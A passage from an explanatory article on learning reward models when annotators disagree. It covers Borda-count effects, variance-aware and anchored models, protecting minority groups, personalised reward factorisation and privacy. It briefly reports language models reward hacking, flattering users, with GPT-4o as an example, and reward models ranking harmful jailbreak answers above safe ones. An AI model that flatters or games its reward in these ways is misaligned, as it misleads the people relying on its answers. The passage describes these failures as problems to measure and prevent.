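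Collecting more comparisons doesn't help. If the 40% valued B at 0.5 instead of 5, they would make the same choices, but B's average value would be 0.2 and A would be the better answer. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove in *Distributional Preference Learning* that no method can always rank answers by average value from such choices, even with unlimited data. They give the example of a chatbot that helps school students apply to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college. Training on these users' comparisons makes the chatbot mention the grants less. That is slightly more convenient for most users, but some of the others may never learn how they could afford college.

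When people choose inconsistently, their comparisons preserve a little information about how strongly they prefer one option. Suppose each person in the first example chooses with the probability that the Bradley–Terry formula gives for their own values. People in the larger group pick A only 73% of the time because they care less, while people in the smaller group pick B more than 99% of the time. B now wins 56% of the comparisons. The fitted rewards correctly rank B above A, but the gap between them is only 0.24, compared with a gap of 1.4 in average value.

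Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculated how large the loss can be when people choose in this way. Suppose everyone's values lie between 0 and 1, and someone who values one answer at 1 and another at 0 picks the first 99.3% of the time. If each person makes one comparison, every training method has some population for which it achieves only about 39% of the best possible average value. This is a worst case, and a typical project may lose much less.

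A project can avoid the problem by asking annotators for numbers. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that a model trained to predict people's ratings by minimising squared error learns the average rating. Whitfill and Slocum trained a model using the amounts that annotators said they would pay for a better answer. It predicted new amounts with 56% less squared error than a model trained only on choices.

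But a given amount has to mean the same thing to every annotator. Whitfill and Slocum divide each annotator's amounts by that annotator's standard deviation, so that people who name large amounts don't dominate. If the smaller group in the first example always used numbers five times as large as the larger group's, this adjustment would put A ahead again, by 0.6 to 0.4. That is right if the smaller group just tends to use big numbers, but wrong if it really has five times as much at stake.

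### Hidden context and the Borda count

Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term hidden context for anything that affects a judgement but isn't an input to the reward model, such as who the annotator is, which instructions they followed or what they were thinking about. They prove that, with hidden context, a reward model trained on pooled judgements ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule. An answer's Borda count is the probability that a randomly chosen annotator prefers it to a randomly chosen alternative.

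The proof assumes unlimited comparisons, pairs drawn at random from a fixed set of answers, and a reward model that can give each answer any score. Real reward models are less flexible, because changing the score of one answer also changes the scores of similar ones. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes a proof that a model with this limitation can rank one answer above another even when every annotator prefers the second.

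With only two answers, the Borda count agrees with the majority, but a third answer can change the result. Suppose 60 cautious lawyers and 40 combative ones judge three answers to the tenant with the broken boiler: A (pay the rent), B (withhold it) and a new one, C. C also recommends withholding the rent but doesn't explain how to set the money aside, so every lawyer thinks it's worse than B. The cautious lawyers rank the answers A, B, C, and the combative ones rank them B, C, A.

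| Answer | Share who prefer it to A | Share who prefer it to B | Share who prefer it to C | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

A is the first choice of 60% of the lawyers, so it beats each of the others in a direct vote, but B has the highest Borda count. If the project compares every pair equally often, B's fitted score is 0.31 higher than A's. With only A and B in the data, A's score was 0.41 higher, even though the lawyers' preferences between the two were the same.

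B moves ahead because its wins over C greatly raise its average win rate, even though nobody wanted C. The reward model predicts each answer's win rate against the alternatives. Training reduces the loss by raising an answer's score when the prediction is below the real win rate and lowering it when the prediction is above. At the best fit the two rates are equal, so the answers with the highest average win rates have the highest scores.

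Reinforcement learning can then magnify the difference. If the reference model is equally likely to produce A and B, and β (the strength of the penalty for departing from the reference model) is 0.1, the ideal language model trained without C in the data would produce A about 58 times as often as B. With C in the data, it would produce B about 21 times as often as A.

The result also depends on how often C appears. If the project samples A and B equally often, B wins only when C makes up more than a fifth of the sampled answers. This matters because language models often produce many versions of the same answer. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to answers with many near-duplicates. The project still has to define "near-duplicate" in a way that separates two legal memos that differ only by the word "not", since that word can reverse the advice.

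Taking a majority vote on each pair before training replaces the Borda count with another voting rule, the Copeland rule, which ranks answers by how many others they beat one-on-one. A beats two, B one and C none, so A comes first again, and a step that looks like data cleaning has changed the advice. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a result that pooled training also follows the majority when each pair has a single judge, but the "majority" for each pair is then just that judge's vote.

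The Borda count also gives annotators a reason to misreport their preferences. If the cautious lawyers pretended to prefer C to B, B's Borda count would fall to 40%, C's would rise to 50%, and A would win with 60%. The reward model would then score C above B, even though every lawyer prefers B to C.

The Borda count can also be defended, because 40% of the lawyers rank A last and none rank B last. Halpern and colleagues say the rule favours broad acceptability over strong support from a narrower majority. The usual criticism is that it rewards blandness. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) illustrate this in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* with three equally large groups who judge summaries. The first group values a long summary at 4, a medium one at 1 and a short one at 0. The second values them at 0, 1 and 4. The third values the medium one at 1 and the others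 at 0.

Long and short summaries each have an average value of 1.33 and medium ones only 1, but medium summaries have the highest Borda count. Their margin depends on how consistently people choose. If people always pick the summary they value more, the medium one beats each of the others 67% of the time. With the random variation that Shirali and colleagues assume, this falls to 50.3%.

Pooling does less harm when people's judgements vary randomly around the average in the same way for every answer. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the Borda count then ranks answers in the same order as their average value. This condition may roughly hold when competent lawyers check answers for simple errors and occasionally make a mistake. It fails when a particular kind of answer divides the lawyers, such as answers about withholding rent.

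### Soft labels, means and spreads

The simplest remedy is to train on soft labels. The reward model then learns a score gap of 0.41, which corresponds to 60% of experts preferring A, instead of treating the preference as unanimous. But an ordinary reward model can't show whether a small gap comes from indifference or from strong, opposing views.

A mean-and-variance reward model predicts two numbers for each answer: the average score across people or circumstances, and how widely the scores spread around it. It treats the scores as following a normal distribution, or bell curve, and predicts

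P(A preferred to B) = Φ((mean of A − mean of B) / √(spread of A² + spread of B²))

where Φ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below the number in brackets, and the spread is a standard deviation. The model can learn about spread from comparisons because a divisive answer has win rates closer to 50%. It sometimes loses to poor answers and sometimes beats excellent ones.

This doesn't recover the lost strength. If 60% of people prefer A to B, the formula must give A the higher mean to match that figure, whatever the spreads are, so A would still come out ahead in the first example. The formula also treats the two scores as independent, although a lawyer who likes A for its caution will probably dislike B for lacking it.

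The spread is more useful as a warning. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this on Anthropic's public preference data, in which some annotators were told to choose the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. The combined data don't show which instruction each annotator had. They trained mean-and-variance models and "categorical" models, which learn a probability for each of several evenly spaced scores instead of assuming a bell curve.

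They then scored pairs of answers, one safe and one harmful, to jailbreak prompts, which try to trick a chatbot into helping with something harmful. For the penalised versions, they replaced each answer's average score with its 1st percentile, the score that only 1% of the predicted distribution falls below. For a bell curve, this is the mean minus 2.33 standard deviations.

| Reward model | Training data | Scores the harmful answer higher | Picks the more helpful answer on ordinary prompts |
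|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and variance | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and variance, penalised | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical, penalised | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The two models that predict a distribution did worse than the standard one on jailbreaks until the researchers applied the penalty. The penalty works here because a helpful but harmful answer scores well under one instruction and badly under the other, so its predicted scores are widely spread. A project could instead record each annotator's instruction and train two separate models, but this isn't possible if annotators interpreted one instruction in two ways without saying so.

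The researchers also used the mean-and-variance model to check the whole dataset. When they trained the model on helpfulness data alone, the answers explained 89% of the variation in scores. The figure was 77% for harmlessness data alone and 53% for the combined data. A project could run the same check before and after adding a new group of experts.

Penalising spread favours uncontroversial answers. In the first example, the true standard deviation is 0.49 for A and 2.45 for B. Subtracting more than about 0.7 times the standard deviation would put A ahead, even though B's average is much higher. That ranking is sensible if B's low scores come from people who can see that it is dangerous. If they come from people who merely have no use for it, the penalty takes away something that others value greatly, as could happen with information about Pell Grants.

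### Adding anchor labels

*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) addresses another weakness of the mean-and-variance model. Comparisons can't determine the size of the spreads or the level of the means, because the predicted probabilities stay the same if you double every mean and spread or add the same constant to every mean.

Their solution is to add two yes-or-no labels to individual answers. The first records whether the answer clears a low bar, and the second whether it clears a high one, so together they sort answers into bad, normal and good. Let z₁ be the point on the standard bell curve that matches the probability of clearing the low bar, and z₂ the point for the high bar. Then

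spread = (high bar − low bar) / (z₁ − z₂)

mean = low bar + spread × z₁

If the bars are at 0 and 1, an answer that 69% of judges place above the low bar and 31% place above the high bar has a mean of 0.5 and a spread of about 1. If those shares are 60% and 40%, the mean is the same but the spread is about 2, because more judges place the answer below the low bar or above the high one.

Fang and colleagues trained reward models on four public datasets with several judgements per pair. They compared one standard model trained on soft labels, another trained on majority votes, a plain mean-and-variance model, and versions with anchor labels. The table gives accuracy for two of the datasets with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. RewardBench and PPE-P are public tests of whether a reward model picks the preferred answer, and PPE-P uses people's votes.

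| Reward model | MultiPref: RewardBench | MultiPref: PPE-P | HelpSteer3: RewardBench | HelpSteer3: PPE-P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, soft labels | 71.7% | 59.3% | 79.4% | 60.9% |
| Standard, majority votes | 75.9% | 57.1% | 77.7% | 60.3% |
| Mean and variance | 73.2% | 57.7% | 78.7% | 60.3% |
| Mean and variance with anchors from DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 80.4% | 58.2% | 83.8% | 61.4% |

The plain mean-and-variance model did about as well as the standard one. Adding anchor labels to soft labels raised accuracy on RewardBench by 8.7 percentage points for one dataset and 4.4 for the other. On PPE-P, accuracy rose by 0.5 points for one dataset and fell by 1.1 for the other. The anchored models still beat nearly all the others on RewardBench when Fang and colleagues supplied only half of the anchor labels.

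However, the anchor labels in these experiments came from an existing reward model or from two DeepSeek language models, not from people. Fang and colleagues cut these models' scores into three bands to make the labels. The other reward models in the table were trained without these scores. The anchored versions may therefore have done better because they were trained on scores from a strong outside model, rather than because the labels fixed the means and spreads. A standard reward model trained with the same extra scores would have been a useful comparison. A single machine's score also contains no information about how far people disagree.

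The team then used the reward models to choose the best of several answers and to train a small language model. The anchored versions again did best, and giving more weight to low percentiles improved the choices. When the language model was trained with the plain mean-and-variance model or the one trained on majority votes, its answers soon got worse because of reward hacking. A separate reward model, UltraRM-13b, did the final scoring. It gives each answer a single score, so the experiment can't show whether people with minority preferences were better off.

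A project that uses experts could collect better anchors by asking several lawyers whether each answer is fit to send to a client and whether it matches the best work they would expect from a colleague. Real differences of opinion among the lawyers would then determine the spread.

### Protecting the worst-served group

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, propose a different compromise. Their rule trains the language model to make the average reward of the worst-served group as high as possible. It begins by finding the groups:

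1. Start with several reward models.
2. Assign each annotator to the model that best predicts their choices.
3. Retrain each model on the annotators assigned to it.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the groups stop changing.

During reinforcement learning, the method repeatedly finds the group with the lowest average reward and adjusts the language model to raise it.

To show why this might be necessary, Chakraborty and colleagues first trained reward models on the pooled choices of two groups of users simulated by GPT-4. When the groups were the same size, the model predicted 66.8% of one group's choices and 70.4% of the other's. When the first group was ten times as large as the second, the model predicted 71.6% of the first group's choices and 42.0% of the second's, which is worse than chance.

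They then measured how often GPT-4, judging on behalf of each group, preferred the trained language model's answers to the original model's. On one set of preferences, with a majority twice the size of the minority, pooled training had a win rate of 57.8% for the majority and 44.0% for the minority, compared with 57.5% and 60.0% for MaxMin. Across three sets of preferences and four group ratios, pooled training had a higher win rate than MaxMin for the first group in only three of 12 comparisons, and never by more than about one percentage point.

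This is weak evidence that a minority can be protected with little loss. Each figure rests on 50 prompts, so a difference of a few points could easily be chance. The groups' wishes may also have been compatible, as they were in a smaller experiment where 80% of the simulated users wanted positive film reviews and 20% wanted short ones. Pooled training produced positive but long reviews, while MaxMin produced positive, short ones. Some disagreements don't allow such a combination. If some experts would tell a tenant to pay the rent and others would say to withhold it, the tenant can't follow both recommendations.

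In the first example, the groups want incompatible things. A language model can give different answers on different occasions, so the worst-served group does best if the model gives A five times in six and B once in six.

| Rule | What the model gives | Average value for the 60% | Average value for the 40% | Average for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest average | Always B | 0 | 5 | 2.0 |
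| Majority | Always A | 1 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Worst-served group | A five times in six | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.83 |

The larger group gets a sixth less value than it would under majority rule. The mix doesn't depend on the sizes of the groups, so a majority of 99% would lose just as much to protect a minority of 1%. If that 1% are careless or mistaken annotators, the rule will protect their errors.

The rule also depends on a zero point, which comparisons can't determine. If we add 1 to both of the larger group's values, so that it values A at 2 and B at 1, nobody's choices change, but the rule now gives A only two times in three. Shirali and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, only a weighted average avoids this dependence on arbitrary constants. Estimating that average still requires some information about which judgements came from the same annotator.

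### Average, majority or worst-off

No experiment can settle which of these rules is right, because they reflect different views of what people owe each other. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) points out that every method of learning from preferences contains some rule for making collective decisions. A developer who uses the default method has therefore chosen a rule too, usually one close to the Borda count.

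The average counts everyone equally and reflects how much they care. It is the natural choice when a policy slightly inconveniences many people but greatly benefits a few, as with the Pell Grants. However, it requires the strength of preferences to be comparable between people, and it gives people a reason to exaggerate. Siththaranjan and colleagues also warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

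Majority rule needs only votes, so nobody gains influence by claiming to care five times as much. It is also easy to explain to the people it affects. Sometimes the group's preferences are circular, so there is no majority winner. Nash learning from human feedback handles this by training the language model to produce a mix of answers that no other mix beats more than half the time. Gölz and colleagues show that this method also has the best possible worst-case guarantee for average value, although it would still choose A in the first example. The main objection to majority rule is that the same minority may lose on every question.

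The case for protecting the worst-served group is strongest when people can't easily go elsewhere and bad service would do them serious harm. A public legal advice service might reasonably accept worse answers on average to avoid failing tenants with unusual needs, but a law firm choosing a house style for memos has less reason to.

Under any of these rules, the result depends on whose judgements the project counts. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) uses sortition, the selection of a representative panel by lottery. A language model trained on such a panel's judgements ranked above one trained on the full pool of raters. Based on the two models' fitted scores, it would win about 61% of direct comparisons. For professional advice, the project would first have to decide whether the panel should represent the profession or its clients.

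Some conflicts disappear if one answer can satisfy both sides. Chua and colleagues give the example of Malaysia's independence, which some people date to 1957, when Malaya became independent, and others to 1963, when Malaysia was formed. An answer can give both dates and explain the difference. Similarly, advice to the tenant can describe both courses of action and the risks of each.

There is a good argument for a common safety standard. Shirali and colleagues suggest that a single policy may be preferable where a broadly accepted notion of truth or safety matters more than individual preferences. A wrong dose is just as dangerous to a patient who prefers confident answers, and harmful instructions can hurt people outside the conversation. Averaging safety with other preferences also lets enough helpfulness outweigh it. This happened in the jailbreak test, where the standard reward model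 scored a quarter of the harmful answers above the safe ones.

A project can instead have lawyers reject unsafe answers first and apply its chosen rule only to the rest. If the lawyers set their minimum standard too high, they will exclude competent minority views as well as dangerous advice.

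## Fitting a reward model to each person

If the same score is used to choose the answers everyone gets, the developer has to decide whether to serve the average, the majority or the worst-off. A personal reward model avoids this choice by predicting how a particular person would score an answer, so cautious advice can score higher for one reader and brief advice for another.

*Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple argument for fitting a reward model to each person. Suppose 51% of people prefer one of two answers to a subjective question, and 49% prefer the other. A model that always gives the more popular answer disappoints 49% of people every time. A model that gives each answer as often as people prefer it disappoints everyone about half the time. A model that adapts to the person asking can give each person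 the answer they prefer.

Training a separate reward model for each person would take far too many judgements. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025) found in experiments that separate models needed about 25 times as much data from each person as a method that shares most of the learning between people.

### Shared features and personal weights

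The shared part is a set of features, each of which measures one quality of an answer. The personal part is a short list of weights, which record how much a person cares about each feature. The score is

score = weight 1 × feature 1 + weight 2 × feature 2 + …

Suppose two lawyers compare answers A and B, and the only features are caution and brevity. The first lawyer's weights are 3 for caution and 1 for brevity, and the second's are 1 for caution and 3 for brevity.

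| | Caution | Brevity | First lawyer's score | Second lawyer's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 0.9 | 0.2 | 2.9 | 1.5 |
| Answer B | 0.4 | 0.8 | 2.0 | 2.8 |
| Chance of choosing A | | | 71% | 21% |

The first lawyer's score for A is 3 × 0.9 + 1 × 0.2, or 2.9. The Bradley–Terry formula turns the 0.9 gap between the two answers' scores into a 71% chance that this lawyer chooses A. For the second lawyer, the gap is −1.3 and the chance is 21%. If half the panel resembles each lawyer, A wins 46% of the comparisons. A pooled model would then put the two answers only 0.15 apart, as if the panel were nearly indifferent, although every lawyer on it has a much stronger preference than that.

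In the first stage of training, the developer learns the features and everyone's weights together, from judgements labelled with a code for the person who made them. Training finds whichever features best predict the choices, so the developer doesn't have to specify features such as caution or brevity. In the second stage, a new person compares a few pairs, and the developer keeps the features fixed and fits only that person's weights. This is an ordinary logistic regression with few unknowns.

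A's score minus B's is 0.5 × the caution weight − 0.6 × the brevity weight, so a new lawyer who picks A probably weights caution at least 1.2 times as heavily as brevity. Further pairs narrow this down only if they differ in other ways. For example, we can't learn how much someone values brevity from their choice between two equally brief answers.

The learned features have no natural names. Doubling every caution score and halving every caution weight would leave all the totals the same, and Shenfeld and colleagues point out that endless other combinations of features and weights fit equally well. They had GPT-4 name each feature after reading the answers that scored highest and lowest on it. The names included "Informal vs. Formal", which resembled the traits the researchers had used to create their simulated users. A project with real lawyers has no known traits to check the names against.

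The size of the weights also needs careful interpretation. A lawyer with weights of 6 and 2 has the same priorities as the first lawyer, but chooses A 86% of the time instead of 71%. This lawyer may care more or just choose more consistently.

### Three versions of the method

*Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024) describes an early method of fitting a reward model to each person. One network takes a few of a person's comparisons and produces a latent variable, a list of numbers that represents whatever about the person affects their choices. The reward model then uses this list and the answer to produce a score. Because the model's scores for different people were on very different scales, the team replaced each raw score with the chance that the person would prefer the answer to others in the data.

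A new person had to answer only two to eight questions. A model built on GPT-2 predicted 74.8% of choices when there were two types of simulated user, one preferring helpful answers and the other honest ones. A pooled model predicted 49.8%. With four types, the figures were 61.5% and 53.5%. But the team had removed the pairs on which all the types agreed, so the pooled model could do little better than guess. The gain would be smaller on ordinary data.

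In 2025 three groups independently proposed the simpler weighted sum. Barreto and colleagues call it a reward-feature model, and Shenfeld and colleagues call it reward factorisation. Bose, Xiong and colleagues call it low-rank reward modelling in *LoRe*. "Low-rank" means that a few features are enough to reproduce a table of every person's score for every answer. Bose and colleagues also require each person's weights to be zero or more and to add up to 1, so that each person's reward function is a blend of the same few.

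**Reward features.** Barreto and colleagues tested their version on simulated people who each liked or disliked 13 measurable qualities, such as length and the number of adverbs. After 10 judgements from each of 500 new people, it correctly predicted about 70% of their other choices. Fitting personal weights to the features of an ordinary pooled model did no better than the pooled model itself, so the judgements used in the first stage have to be labelled by person. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, shown the same 10 judgements in a prompt, did no better than chance, but both are old and current models might do better.

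Barreto and colleagues also used the scores to pick the best of up to 40 ready-made answers for each simulated person. The answers picked this way beat those picked using a pooled model, and the advantage grew with the number of answers to choose from. A developer can therefore personalise answers without training a language model for each reader.

Using reward factorisation, Shenfeld and colleagues needed only five judgements from a simulated user to beat a pooled model. When they chose each new pair of responses to reduce uncertainty about the user's weights, 15 pairs were as informative as more than 40 random ones.

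This study is the most direct test on real readers. Twenty-eight volunteers each compared 30 pairs of answers. The first 15 choices determined the volunteer's weights. Each of the other 15 pairs contained an answer from GPT-4o and a version adapted to those weights. Volunteers preferred the adapted answer 67% of the time, with a plausible range of 57% to 77%.

This is encouraging, especially as the features came from simulated users. But some of the adaptations may have been improvements almost anyone would like. Showing volunteers some answers adapted to another volunteer's weights would have separated the benefit of personalisation from the benefit of rewriting the answer at all.

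**Low-rank modelling.** Bose and colleagues compared several methods on new people from three datasets. In one dataset, workers had compared summaries of Reddit posts. The table gives results for two sizes of training set.

| Dataset | Judgements from each new person | Pooled model | Latent-variable model | Low-rank model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 simulated users with very diverse tastes | 9 | 86.4% | 86.5% | 93.3% |
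| 20 Reddit workers, 100 judgements from each training worker | 50 | 60.0% | 62.1% | 66.2% |
| 20 Reddit workers, 150 judgements from each training worker | 50 | 64.3% | 62.7% | 66.7% |
| 643 PRISM participants | About 4 | 61.0% | 58.2% | 71.0% |

On the Reddit data, the low-rank model's lead over the pooled model fell from 6.2 points to 2.4 when each training worker supplied 150 judgements instead of 100. Part of the original lead probably came from the pooled model having too little data. The workers had made about 4,000 judgements each, so the experiment used only a small fraction of them, and the lead might shrink further if the rest were used.

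The PRISM result is the most impressive and the most puzzling. Four choices between two answers can produce only 16 patterns, so they reveal little about a person's taste. Some of the 10-point gain may come from better shared features rather than from learning each person's preferences. Giving every new participant the same average weights would show how much of the gain comes from those features.

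*Personalized Alignment Revisited* (Kang, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Rezk and colleagues in which models without personalisation often matched or beat personalised ones, both at predicting choices and in the quality of the final answers. A project should therefore always train a pooled model on the same data for comparison.

### How varied the annotators need to be

Given a fixed budget, a project can buy many judgements from a few experts or a few from many. Barreto and colleagues analysed how closely a reward model's average loss on its training data matches its loss across the whole population. With m people who make n judgements each, the variance of that average is

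(variance within people / n + variance between people) / m

Suppose the variance is 0.09 within people and 0.01 between them. The typical error is 0.033 with 10 lawyers who make 100 judgements each, and 0.014 with 100 lawyers who make 10 each. Even unlimited judgements from the 10 lawyers would reduce the error only to 0.032, because more judgements from the same people can't show how the rest of the profession differs.

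A sensible approach is to recruit many experts, collect a few dozen judgements from each, and have several experts judge some of the same pairs. Taken literally, the formula implies collecting only one judgement per person, but a single judgement gives almost no information about someone's weights, and Shenfeld and colleagues' method also needs several people to judge the same pairs.

The experts also have to differ in how much they care about one feature relative to another. Suppose the training panel contains only lawyers with weights of (3, 1) and (6, 2), who all care three times as much about caution as about brevity. If training wrongly gave answer A features of (1.0, −0.1) instead of (0.9, 0.2), its score would still be 2.9 for the first kind of lawyer and 5.8 for the second, so no judgement from this panel could reveal the mistake. A new lawyer with weights of (1, 3) would then get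 a score of 0.7 for A instead of 1.5. Adding one such lawyer to the panel would reveal the mistake.

Kang formalizes this idea as a condition on user diversity. People's weights must differ enough to reveal any error in the features that could change which answer is best for someone. A set of weights that spans the feature space meets this condition, though spanning isn't required. With two features, spanning the space takes two people whose weights are in different proportions.

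Kang studies a system that repeatedly recommends answers, observes people's choices and refits the model. If the condition holds, the total loss from recommending answers that aren't a person's favourite stays below a fixed limit, however long the system runs. If the condition fails, the total loss grows with the logarithm of the number of rounds. For data collected in advance, the expected loss falls exponentially as the dataset grows.

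These results depend on strong assumptions. The set of users must be fixed, every user must be represented in the data, and each user's scores must be a weighted sum of shared features. Each user's best answer must also score higher than the second best by at least some fixed margin, which is doubtful for legal advice, where two answers are often about equally good.

The margin also makes it hard to interpret the claim that diversity is necessary. The diversity condition fails only if two versions of the model give everyone almost identical scores and still recommend different answers. But a tiny change in scores can't overturn a fixed margin, so Kang's background assumptions seem to guarantee the condition. In fact, the theorem about data collected in advance doesn't list diversity among its assumptions.

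Kang's experiments used no human judgements. In the main one, 10 simulated users with 10 features made choices over 400,000 rounds. Nearly all of the loss came early and the total then levelled off, as the theory predicts. The simulated users were diverse, so this doesn't test what happens when users are too similar. The simple algebra in the two-lawyer example is therefore a stronger practical reason to use a varied panel than these theorems are.

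### Learning without annotators' identities

Many existing datasets do not record who made each judgement. *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback* (Kalra, Novoseller and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to learn from such datasets and tests it on simulated driving and robot tasks rather than on language models.

The method subtracts the features of the rejected option from those of the chosen one. The difference is (0.5, −0.6) for someone who picks answer A over B, and (−0.5, 0.6) for someone who picks B. These point in opposite directions along the same line, so principal component analysis, a standard statistical technique, can find the line without a record of who chose what. The method keeps both directions as possible preferences. When a new person makes some comparisons, it gives more weight to the directions that predict that person's choices well.

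Reversing a choice leaves the difference between the two options on the same line, so the method learns mainly how the options differ and very little from which one people preferred. If the answers in a legal dataset varied mostly in formatting, the method might find a direction for formatting even if no lawyer cared about it.

In the hardest tests, each simulated user wanted a robot arm to do a particular kitchen job, such as opening the microwave or moving the kettle. Kalra and colleagues compared a single reward model with versions of their method trained with and without identities. They measured how well each predicted users' choices, and how often a robot trained on its scores did the right job.

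| Possible jobs | Measure | Single model | Without identities | With identities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Choices predicted | 50.0% | 90.4% | 100.0% |
| 2 | Jobs done | 27.4% | 33.4% | 83.4% |
| 3 | Choices predicted | 53.2% | 82.7% | 84.1% |
| 3 | Jobs done | 18.1% | 24.3% | 79.9% |
| 4 | Choices predicted | 55.3% | 72.2% | 78.4% |
| 4 | Jobs done | 0.0% | 4.6% | 66.1% |

With three possible jobs, the two versions predicted choices almost equally well, but the robot succeeded more than three times as often with the version that used identities. A reward model can therefore predict held-out comparisons well and still work poorly for training. This also applies to the language-model studies, since much of their evidence is accuracy at predicting choices.

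The method also predicted choices better than Poddar and colleagues' approach in all six main tests. But that approach did little better than guessing in four of them, and Kalra and colleagues report that it sometimes failed to learn anything about individuals. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about how their method would do against a latent-variable model that trained properly. The robot results give a new project another reason to record who made each judgement.

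### When a person is inconsistent

A personal reward model may fit noise. Suppose a lawyer with no preference between cautious and brief answers compares one of each five times, tossing a coin to choose each time. There is a 37.5% chance that the same kind of answer will win at least four of the five comparisons. The model would then learn a preference the lawyer doesn't have.

Shenfeld and colleagues reduce this risk by penalising large weights, so that a few choices can't produce an extreme profile. Pulling the weights towards the panel's average instead of towards zero would be a further improvement, because someone who has made few judgements would then get roughly the pooled score. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) criticises earlier factorisation methods for estimating each person's weights in isolation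 and as single numbers, with no measure of uncertainty. It instead estimates a range of plausible weights for each person.

Some evidence suggests that moderate inconsistency is tolerable. Poddar and colleagues reversed a random 25% of the answers that simulated users gave to the introductory questions, and their model still beat a pooled one. When they reversed half, the answers contained no information and the two models did equally well.

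An annotator's habits also become clearer over many annotations. *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (Chen, Hong and colleagues, 2026) studied four annotators who labelled how pairs of sentences relate and explained each label. After the researchers reduced the influence of the sentences themselves, a classifier identified the annotator 57.3% of the time from a single annotation, compared with 25% for guessing, and 96.4% of the time from groups of 50. Some of these habits are matters of writing style, such as long explanations or frequent use of "might", rather than preferences about answers.

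Random reversals are the easiest kind of inconsistency to handle. A steady bias, such as always picking the longer memo, is harder because a personal model will treat it as a taste if its features can represent it. The simplest safeguard against fitting noise is to hold back some of each person's judgements from training and use the personal model only where it predicts those judgements better than the pooled model does.

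### Flattery and matters of fact

People tend to give higher ratings to answers that agree with them, so a personal reward model could learn how much agreement each reader likes and reward it. A pooled model can also reward flattery, as OpenAI found with GPT-4o, but it can't tailor the flattery to each reader. The 67% result with volunteers doesn't rule this problem out, because flattered readers would also prefer the adapted answers.

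Defenders of personalisation can reply that the method doesn't have to personalise everything. Barreto and colleagues note that developers can easily add hand-made features for agreed standards, such as safety and factuality. The weights on those features should be the same for everyone, because otherwise a reader who prefers confident errors would get a reward model with a low weight on factuality.

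Even a fixed weight on correctness may not be enough. Suppose answer A states the correct notice period for an eviction and answer B states a wrong one. The lawyer with weights of (1, 3) scores B higher by 1.3, so a bonus of 1 for correctness leaves B ahead. A bonus of 2 would put A ahead for this lawyer, but not for a reader with weights of (1, 10), who scores B higher by 5.5. Bose and colleagues' rule that weights add up to 1 limits this problem. If every feature also lies between 0 and 1, differences in taste cannot change the gap by more than 1, so with any larger bonus the correct answer scores higher. Rejecting wrong answers before applying anyone's weights is simpler still.

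Flattery is harder to exclude than factual error because it can be part of features that seem harmless, such as warmth. A project can test for flattery by asking the same question twice, with the reader expressing opposite opinions. The substance of the advice should stay the same, though the tone may reasonably change.

People sometimes disagree about whether a question is a matter of taste. Barreto and colleagues' example of 51% and 49% is persuasive when the question is subjective. But if 49% of doctors prefer a dangerous dose, the right response is to find out why, not to give each doctor the dose they prefer. Personal models suit disagreements that remain after researchers have ruled out mistakes, missing facts and unclear instructions.

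### Privacy

A person's list of weights is a small psychological profile. If it predicts which answers about abortion, debt or depression they prefer, it could reveal their religion, finances or health, even if the features have no names. Annotators also risk losing work, because an employer could use their weights to find the strictest lawyers on a panel and stop hiring them.

Barreto and colleagues' design partly protects people's privacy. The training data needs only a code for each person, not a name. Learning a new reader's weights takes so little computing that the reader's own device could do it, and the developer's servers would then hold only the shared features.

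Codes do not guarantee anonymity, however, because they group a person's work together. In Chen and colleagues' study, that grouping raised a classifier's rate of identifying people from about 57% to 96%. The classifier chose between only four people and learned from examples of each person's work, but an employer would have such examples too. Kalra and colleagues' method allows a project to remove the codes, which offers more protection but makes it impossible to measure one person's consistency. A project can instead keep the codes under restricted access and leave written explanations out of any public release.

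### When a doctor judges and a patient reads

These methods usually assume that the person who compares the answers will also use the model. In expert annotation, a doctor may compare the answers while a patient uses the model. Weights fitted to the doctor's comparisons describe the doctor's outlook, and there is no good reason to apply them to the patient. The patient's comparisons are a better guide to tone and level of detail, but not to whether a dose is safe.

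Some features, such as "caution", mix the two. Caution covers both how likely a treatment is to cause harm, which the doctor should judge, and how much harm is worth risking for a cure, which is largely up to the patient. As with the housing lawyers and tenants, doctors can first reject answers that misstate the risks. The patient's weights then apply only to the remaining answers, so that a patient who likes short answers is still told to call an ambulance if they need one.

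When a system recommends treatments to clinicians, the reader is also a doctor. Personal weights are reasonable there for layout and length, but risky for the choice of treatment. A clinician who has never started a patient on a drug may keep rejecting it, as in the example from Singh and colleagues. A personal model would learn from those rejections to stop recommending the drug to the person who most needs help with it.

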